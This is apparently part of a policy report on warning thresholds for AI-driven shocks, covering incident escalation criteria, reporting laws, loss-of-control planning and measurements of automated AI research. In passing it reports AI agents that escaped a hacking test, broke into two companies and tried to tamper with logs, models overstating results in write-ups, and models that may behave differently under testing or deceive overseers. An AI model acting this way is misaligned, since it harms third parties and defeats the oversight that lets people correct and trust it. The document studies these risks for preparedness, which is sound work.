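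The first threshold could be a 15% shortfall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25. The July 2025 data would have met it, and the Labor Department would then have had to check the result against government records and test whether states could handle a surge in claims. The second threshold could be a similar gap among workers in their thirties, or a rise in layoffs in exposed occupations, confirmed in government data. Meeting it would justify extending benefits and paying people who had never found a first job.

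The department would have to fix the formula in advance, because the study's main result has changed with its method. Job postings would be a poor substitute for payroll data. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap between the most and least exposed occupations at 40% in July and 29% in September, so a 35% threshold would have been met in July but not in September. The payroll measure is steadier, but ADP owns the records, and the department would need a guarantee of continued access before tying payments to them.

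## Deciding when an AI failure is an emergency

Governments do not track AI failures as regularly as they track jobs. Officials usually learn of a failure from the company involved or the press, then have to decide whether it needs an emergency response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reserves the term "AI catastrophe" for events at least as destructive as a major natural disaster, whether they kill people, injure many or destroy property. That definition is easy to apply afterwards, but officials need a test they can use while the facts are incomplete and a response can still limit the harm.

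*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, should trigger an emergency response. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Francesca Gomez and colleagues, April 2026) proposed criteria for when a failure in one country should concern other countries.

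### Eight questions for an assessor

The team started from the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, and eight frameworks from fields such as disaster relief, banking, nuclear safety and aviation. It looked for the smallest set of questions that would settle whether an incident needs an international response, and arranged them in a flowchart:

1. Was AI a cause? A doubtful contribution is enough to continue, while someone looks for better evidence.
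2. Is the system in scope? The framework excludes no field, not even the military.
3. Has an immediate trigger occurred? There are three: an AI has given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment; or the developer cannot confirm that it can still correct the system or shut it down.
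4. Does the incident belong to a pattern? The assessor adds together the harm from incidents that share a root cause and fall within about 30 to 90 days of each other.
5. Does the harm reach one of the top two levels of a five-level severity scale?
6. Has the harm reached several countries, or is it spreading towards them?
7. Will permanent damage in one country have consequences for others?
8. Did a near miss expose a weakness that other systems may share?

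A government escalates an AI failure to mobilise other governments when there is an immediate trigger, severe harm or permanent damage with foreign consequences. It also escalates when the failure harms several countries or when only action abroad can contain its spread. After a near miss, it issues an alert to share information or offer help.

The immediate triggers do not require confirmed harm, because by the time harm is confirmed it may be too late to intervene. For example, a developer may discover that someone has copied its model, but it cannot see what the thief does next.

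### The public-health precedent

The immediate triggers resemble a list in the International Health Regulations, which nearly every country has accepted and which came into force in 2007. Each country has an office that assesses reports of unusual health events. Four diseases go straight to the World Health Organization (WHO): smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, new subtypes of human influenza, and SARS. For other events, the office asks four questions:

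- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment, even if it does not know the cause. The WHO's director-general decides separately whether to declare an emergency, after consulting a committee of experts.

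Much of this would suit AI. Like the flood plans, the regulations set a low threshold for telling others and a higher one for declaring an emergency. A serious and unusual event qualifies even if nobody yet knows whether it will spread. The regulations also avoid a long argument over causes, which can take months to settle in AI.

The surveillance behind the rules is harder to copy for AI. Hospitals and laboratories detect outbreaks and report them to the state, and epidemiologists can estimate how many people each patient will infect. With AI, often only a private developer can see the first signs of a failure, and it has a commercial interest in judging them minor. No international body has the WHO's role for AI, and no treaty requires states to report AI failures to one.

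A country that reports an outbreak may suffer trade restrictions as a result, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins similarly fear that a developer which discloses a dangerous capability will attract a crackdown. Even prompt notice does not guarantee action. The WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, yet the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) cites a later judgment that February was "a lost month".

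### Ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten cases that they deliberately chose to be varied and awkward. Nearly all came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalation | State hackers' use of Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage; sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence; propaganda planted online for AI models to learn from |
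| Alert | An exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly defamed a programmer who had rejected its code |
| No action | A foiled ricin plot in India; the Israeli military's AI targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities before a school shooting in Canada |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents where investigators could trace what the AI did, such as the espionage case. But the researchers who designed the criteria also applied them, so the results don't show whether two duty officers in different countries would agree.

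Some outcomes also fit the rules poorly. The framework excludes no field, yet the team dropped the Israeli case because it was military. The ricin case ended in no action with AI's role unknown, although the rules require assessors to keep doubtful cases open while they investigate. The severity question does not mention borders, so a grave accident that one country could handle alone would still lead to escalation. This contradicts the framework's stated purpose of reserving international action for cases where a national response is not enough.

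The severity scale has no adequate category for manipulation or psychological harm. Assessors also have no definition of a single incident, so they must decide what counts as one. If a chatbot repeats the same falsehood to 10,000 people, they could record one serious failure or 10,000 trivial ones, and only the serious one might cross the threshold.

The available data are limited. When researchers reviewed the AI Incident Database, only 214 of more than 750 entries had annotations under its main harm taxonomy, and more than a third of recent incidents have no known developer. Most entries appear weeks or months after the event. The OECD's automated monitor takes one to four days, but it relies on news articles and favours those in English. The Russian influence campaign left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered it, so requiring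 only developers to report incidents would not have revealed it.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's account. In June, an engineer downloaded a compromised programming tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and after several interviews sent him a coding test containing malware.

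On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two more developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script, and within four minutes they had emptied five online wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP. They then took bitcoin and other currencies. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, an accusation North Korea denies.

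Under the framework, the AI tool's reported role is enough to answer yes to the question about cause. No immediate trigger applies, since there is no report that anyone stole a model's weights or that Binance could not switch the tool off. The search for a pattern would probably fail, because the window for incidents linked by a common adversary is about 60 days, and more than 60 days passed between the June infection and the September approach. The June infection also had no known AI component, so a database of AI incidents might not have included it.

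An assessor would almost certainly put the $6.3 billion loss in one of the top two levels, which is enough to escalate. The answer to the question about permanent damage also supports escalation. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) reports that the company had replenished 98% of the affected assets, so customers may lose little. But only about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the stolen assets, had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. If the FBI is right, North Korea may keep the remaining $3.5 billion or so, which is a problem for other governments too.

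By the time the loss was large enough to measure, the money had gone, and escalation could only have helped to trace and freeze it. Escalation would have been more useful on 20 October, when the attackers took over the AI tool and nobody had yet lost anything. But the framework could have produced at most an alert that day, and only if Binance had noticed the takeover.

There is a good argument that this was hardly an AI incident. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, who runs a security company, on the poisoned software, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the excessive permissions: "None of it required a model." He thinks the new element is that the victim had an AI tool the attackers could use. Even without that tool, they might have reached the two developers' computers another way.

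Segal's point exposes a flaw in the question about cause. As more companies give AI tools access to their internal systems, most large cybercrimes will involve one, and a test that counts any contribution from AI will soon exclude very few cases. It would be better to respond to the theft and the AI element separately. Police and financial regulators can pursue the stolen money without settling how much the AI tool mattered. The tool's involvement justifies warning other companies whose tools have similar access, even if Binance's attackers could have succeeded without it.

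### What developers must report

Three laws now require reports of serious AI incidents, or soon will.

| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline for the first report | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code of practice specifies 2 to 15 days | 2 August 2025, with EU enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
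| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national market surveillance authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other cases | Originally 2 August 2026; in practice 2 December 2027 or later |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
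| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The reporting duty in Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. The EU has postponed its main rules for these systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, so the duty has little to apply to before then. Developers of general-purpose models already have to report under Article 55.

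The AI Act defines a serious incident by its result: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The fundamental-rights category is hard to apply quickly, because an engineer on duty cannot easily tell whether a malfunction has infringed EU law.

SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident, but it counts the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's most dangerous model and no one was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this law. The European code handles this better because it asks for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights. SB 53 does cover one kind of incident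 before it causes harm, in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The Binance theft would probably fall outside all three laws. The loss was six times SB 53's $1 billion property-damage threshold for a catastrophic risk, but Binance is not a frontier developer. Even if its tool ran on a frontier model, the model's developer would have to report the theft only if the model had materially contributed to it and acted without meaningful human oversight. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms, fits better because its criteria for a major incident include losses above €100,000, regardless of who or what caused them.

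All these deadlines are much longer than four minutes. A report within 72 hours can help other companies protect themselves and help a government find the cause, but it cannot stop a fast attack. Stopping one requires controls that are already in place, such as a limit on how much money can leave a wallet without a person's approval.

### Planning for loss of control

An AI that its developer could no longer switch off would meet one of the immediate triggers, but escalation helps little if nobody has decided what to do next. *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025), describes four runs of a crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security, and had to recommend a response. The report concludes that the government needs a detailed plan before such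 a crisis.

An exercise cannot show how likely the crisis is, so a better basis for planning is how few options would remain once an AI had spread. Vermeer, who also worked on the exercise, examined ways to counter a rogue AI that had already copied itself around the world, and judged that existing technical tools were unlikely to be reliable. One idea is to release a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one, but the second AI might also escape control. He concludes that countries acting alone and at short notice would take large risks and probably fail.

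Late action avoids very little of the loss (a very low r in the rule p > C/(rL)), so a plan is valuable mainly if it speeds up the early response. If a plan costs $50 million and would avoid just 1% of a $1 trillion loss, it is worth having when the chance of that loss exceeds 0.5%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why planning for loss of control can make sense even if a government thinks it unlikely.

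Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that there is much work on preventing loss of control but very little on what to do once it has begun. His framework consists of response, which means containing the system and neutralising the threat, and resilience, which means preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand it. In the escalation study's sequence, responders first stop the harmful process, then regain control of the system, restore its technical state, and finally repair the damage to society. They can judge within hours whether the first step has succeeded, but may need years to judge the last.

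Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection may not contain an advanced AI, especially if it gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Early detection now depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently when tested. They therefore recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who disclose problems. They also want developers to rehearse their escalation procedures, which would reveal gaps with little effort.

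Nobody has seen a large loss of control over AI, so even a detailed plan could be written for the wrong event. The early steps, such as deciding who contacts the developer and who can order a shutdown, would be much the same in most versions of the crisis, so it makes sense to plan those in the most detail.

### Failures that build up slowly

Many harmful failures never produce a single event large enough to report. Suppose bad medical advice from a chatbot seriously injures 20 people a month. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by harm to more than 50 people in a single incident, so these injuries would never meet the definition, however long the problem lasted. Adding up the injuries over 60 days would give 40, still below the threshold, while adding them up over six months would give 120. DORA requires financial firms to add up related incidents over six months and to check for such patterns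 every month. However, a longer period also links more unrelated incidents.

Adding up incidents does not show whether a harm that is always present has become an emergency. In one of the ten test cases, about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of risk such as mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence. Some of them would be unwell even if they did not use a chatbot, so the total alone does not measure how much harm the product does. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend defining a baseline for such harms and deciding in advance what rate or size of change should trigger escalation. For psychological harm, that would mean comparing similar people who use chatbots different amounts, which requires data that only the developers hold.

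Loss of control may also begin with small failures. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, distinguish several degrees of it, the mildest of which would fall below the American threshold for a national-level event. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. An AI that probes which of its actions people notice may do no measurable harm, leaving nothing for an incident database to record. Testing a model's capabilities is a separate safeguard and does not replace recording how deployed models behave.

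Those records depend on people's willingness to report near misses. Aviation investigators obtain such reports partly because their inquiries do not assign blame. AI law does less to encourage them. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires separate reports of near misses, and under the European code some information about them may arrive only in a final report, up to 60 days after a serious incident is resolved. Segal describes the same problem inside companies. An employee who ran malware during a job interview has to admit to looking for another job in order to report it, so Segal advises employers to promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such an incident.

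A watch-list entry for system failures could therefore have two thresholds. Any of the framework's three immediate triggers, or the hijacking of an AI tool with access to critical systems, would meet the first. The company would then have to tell a named agency within 24 hours, even without proof of harm or of AI's exact role, and the agency would warn others at risk. The second threshold would be a marked rise above the baseline in related incidents over six months, which would trigger an investigation. If Binance had noticed the misuse of its AI tool on 20 October, the first threshold would have required a report by the next day, eight days before the theft.

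## Automated AI research as a shock watched for in advance

Governments responded to most of the earlier shocks only after the shocks had started. Governments can still prepare for automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because companies and outside auditors are already measuring how close it is.

Many analysts rank automated AI research first among the shocks to watch for because it could shorten the warning time for all the others. Suppose that, at the present pace, AI is 24 months away from being able to help design a dangerous virus, and that a programme started now would take 18 months to prepare vaccines. The programme would finish six months early. If automated research doubled the pace, AI would have this ability in 12 months, six months before the vaccines were ready.

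*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, points out that the lost time matters more in some fields than in others. In cyber security, attackers and defenders can both use faster AI. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and administer every dose of a vaccine. Replacing the encryption in hospital equipment or rebuilding a state's unemployment system is slow for similar reasons.

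Automation could also weaken oversight, because people who do less of the research have fewer chances to notice problems. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, reached the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and that OpenAI paused its model training afterward.

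### How AI progress could feed on itself

An AI system that can do research adds to its developer's workforce, and the larger workforce then produces a better system. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work, so these computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

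Even a workforce of that size might not speed up progress for long, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The paper models the two effects with one equation, in which A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

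Historical data on three subfields of AI research give average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next two take 3.4 and 2.6 months, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start. But the data are limited, and in two of the three subfields the 90% range for λ/β includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. Developers were also buying far more chips during those years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from hardware.

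The equation leaves out computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas and which may be the most important constraint. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. The constraint is much looser if small experiments are a good guide to how large models will behave, but there is not enough data to tell which is true.

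Some experiments also take a long time no matter how many researchers work on them. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, so by the third doubling in the example, software quality would be doubling in less time than one training run takes. Developers could keep improving an existing model after its main training, or find ways to train faster, but it is unclear how much either would help.

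Some research tasks may be hard to automate. If a fifth of the work still needs people and AI does the rest instantly, research becomes at most five times as fast (1/0.2). The amount of code AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, but people still had to choose the experiments, wait for them and interpret the results.

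### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

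Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the letter as a request to prepare for future coordination, not to slow down immediately.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the letter's claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace it is a good response. It found empirical support for the first claim, though predicted dates vary widely. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while the research organisation METR predicts, using a simple forecast, that AI will do over 99% of the tasks by 2032. The other two claims rest more on qualitative arguments, which IFP could not rule out. IFP also warned that full automation might only sustain the present rate of progress.

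IFP defines pacing more narrowly than the letter does. The government would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed that level, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into safety research or into spreading the benefits of existing models. AI could still improve much faster under this approach than it does today.

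Of IFP's 23 recommendations, the ones most useful for a watch list would let the government see what is happening and check what companies tell it. Congress would require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research and to report incidents. CAISI would get at least $84 million a year and direct access to senior officials. It would also lead a consortium with industry to develop ways of verifying how developers use their chips and to build a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. Other measures would strengthen defences against cyber and biological attacks, which would be worthwhile even if AI research never accelerated.

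Some of the recommendations are in tension. IFP wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend America's lead over China, but it also wants the two countries to work together on managing rapid progress. A longer lead would give the United States more time and bargaining power. But China retaliated within ten days of the American export restrictions of September 2025, and another round could make cooperation harder.

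### Two thresholds

In 2025, before the letter, 20 specialists from several countries met for a two-day workshop on what developers should have in place before AI takes over their research. The workshop led to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a proposal with contributors from American, Canadian, Chinese and other institutions. It sets two thresholds.

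| | Threshold One: automation | Threshold Two: rapid improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Giving up AI agents would cost a developer more productivity than laying off half its software engineers and researchers | AI agents can quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help |
| Indicators | How much code AI writes on its own; whether it can do work that takes people weeks; how helpful staff find it | The same, plus the speed of algorithmic progress, controlled trials of how much AI helps staff, and progress on tests of dangerous skills |
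| Measures due by then | Developers fully understand how they train their systems and check that they are safe, and can detect AI agents seriously misusing computing power | Developers quickly tell their governments about new catastrophic risks, and can prevent people or AI systems from stealing critical software |

For Threshold Two, "quickly" means within about a year, and "catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The threshold allows for up to 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues stress that AI may never cross this threshold, and they propose no specific metric for it because they think the necessary evidence is hard to specify in advance.

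The proposal describes both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", and it requires no named body to act when a developer crosses one. Yet it also says that most of the safety practices need more than two years of preparation. Under Haasnoot and colleagues' rule for the latest moment to decide, a developer that crosses Threshold One at the end of 2026 should have started preparing before the end of 2024, when the proposal did not yet exist.

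The indicators also differ in quality. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because its sample was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Controlled trials and outside audits cost more than staff surveys but are harder to misread.

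### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR publishes the best-known measure of progress towards automation. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cyber security, and records how long they take. It then has an AI attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the time a person needed. The AI's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its chance of success on this curve is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an AI can work unsupervised.

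In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the tests had become too easy. Of the 228 tasks METR (2026) was using, only 31 took people eight hours or longer. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable.

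METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. In one task, the models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful.

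Estimates of how fast the time horizon grows depend on the period measured. IFP uses a doubling time of about seven months, while estimates for recent years are three or four months. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach a month of work (about 167 hours) in May 2028 with a doubling time of seven months, in May 2027 with four, and in January 2027 with three.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty about human task times affects the results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a doubling time of four months, such an error would make a trigger set at a fixed number of hours fire nearly five months early or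 late.

Steady growth in the time horizon does not imply steady growth in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the same 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

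### How much faster Anthropic is moving

A government most needs to know whether AI is already speeding up its own development. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

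METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

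Based on these figures, Anthropic may be close to Threshold One or past it. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, removing its contribution would reduce the pace to about 1.2, a loss of 38%. The real loss would be larger, because Anthropic's researchers already used some AI during the earlier period. Losing half the staff might slow progress by more or less than that, since progress also depends on chips.

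Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed and describe what kind of evidence was missing.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Other studies test whether AI can do the parts of research that need judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. It used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. IFP cites another result, on an open problem in AI safety, in which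 Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time achieved 23%.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) set two models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. In July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

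These studies disagree partly because some cover more of the job than others. An AI can be very good at choosing the next experiment and still fail at a whole project, because errors accumulate. If a project has ten steps and the AI gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes without a mistake only about 35% of the time.

How researchers judge success also matters. Developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, and METR's older tasks were of this kind. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to satisfy people who knew the subject, a standard that a program cannot easily score.

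The studies also tested models of different ages. Jaffe and Sherburn used a newer Claude model than Epoch AI did, and at the rate of improvement they report, a failure in July may be a poor guide to what models can do in December. IFP notes that, as of August, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up across the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models.

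A company can also move twice as fast while people still make the important decisions, so METR's estimate is compatible with the failures that Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues found. Together, the results suggest that AI greatly speeds up well-defined research work, but that at least the public versions can't yet run the feedback loop by themselves. Epoch AI's test deserves particular weight because the loop depends on AI inventing methods that make the next model better.

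### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, 125 days after the letter, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). OpenAI's pause in July had followed a security breach, but Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's. The postponement is therefore the clearest case so far of a developer accepting a substantial delay as a precaution against automated research.

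The AI Futures Project (2026), a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. On that estimate, Anthropic is giving up two to three weeks for every day the world gains. A large difference is unsurprising, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped. Two or three days would barely help a vaccine programme or the replacement of encryption.

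The estimate measures only the delay, though. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models harder to steal, the added security will outlast the delay. Clymer and colleagues want such security, among other measures, in place before Threshold Two.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about 76 days apart. If work on each model could begin only once the previous one was helping, the wait would lengthen a 76-day cycle by at most 18% and a 30-day cycle by up to 47%. A fixed wait for each model therefore slows the feedback loop proportionally more as the loop speeds up, which makes it more effective than a single delay.

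The small gain from Anthropic's delay supports the letter's argument about acting alone. A delay shared by all the leading developers would postpone dangerous capabilities for longer, but each company would need confidence that the others were complying. The verification tools IFP recommends could provide some of that confidence, but they would take time to build.

### An entry that changes the others

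Most indicators of automated AI research are inside companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what to report. METR got its evidence only because Anthropic agreed to share it. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company. A standing duty to give CAISI the full version of such audits would be more dependable and would cover every leading developer.

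One indicator is the share of research work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic reports that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Another indicator is how much AI speeds up research, although it is easy to dispute whether a sharp threshold has been crossed. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

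Nothing important changes when a measure rises from 1.97 to 2, so the first threshold should be low and the response inexpensive. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why a low threshold should come with an inexpensive response. It agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

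The first threshold could be an audited speed-up of 1.5 times at any leading developer. METR's October estimate would have met it. Once the threshold was met, CAISI would examine the unredacted evidence, and the owner of every other entry on the watch list would recalculate that entry's warning time. At twice the previous pace, for example, nine months of warning would shrink to four and a half, and the entry's owner might have to start work at once.

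The second threshold could be an audited threefold speed-up plus success on a test like Epoch AI's, in which an AI must match most of the gain from a human training method it has never seen. The best result in October was 15%. If this threshold were met, developers would then need to have the protections against theft that Clymer and colleagues describe, and to run automated research in isolated computer networks. The government would also need the power to pause particular research workloads, and Congress would have to grant that power beforehand. Several bills would give the government new powers over frontier AI, but none has become law.

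## How well forecasters foresaw AI progress

To recalculate a warning time, the owner of a watch-list entry needs a forecast of when AI will gain a particular ability. Forecasters have tended to expect such abilities later than they arrived, sometimes by years. Their record is more mixed on how quickly people adopt AI and how governments react to it.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 97% per step it will succeed 54% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Longer tasks stay out of reach for longer. With 100 steps, the corresponding success rates are 0.003%, 5% and 37%. Even if every step improved gradually, anyone who looked only at completed tasks would see almost no successes for a long time and then a new ability.

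The calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. A model that corrects its mistakes will do better than calculated, and one with a specific weakness may fail at the same step every time.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reported that developers could predict fairly accurately how a model's average error at predicting text would fall as they added data, computing power and parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They could not predict particular skills in the same way. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was right 80% of the time.

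Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many such jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

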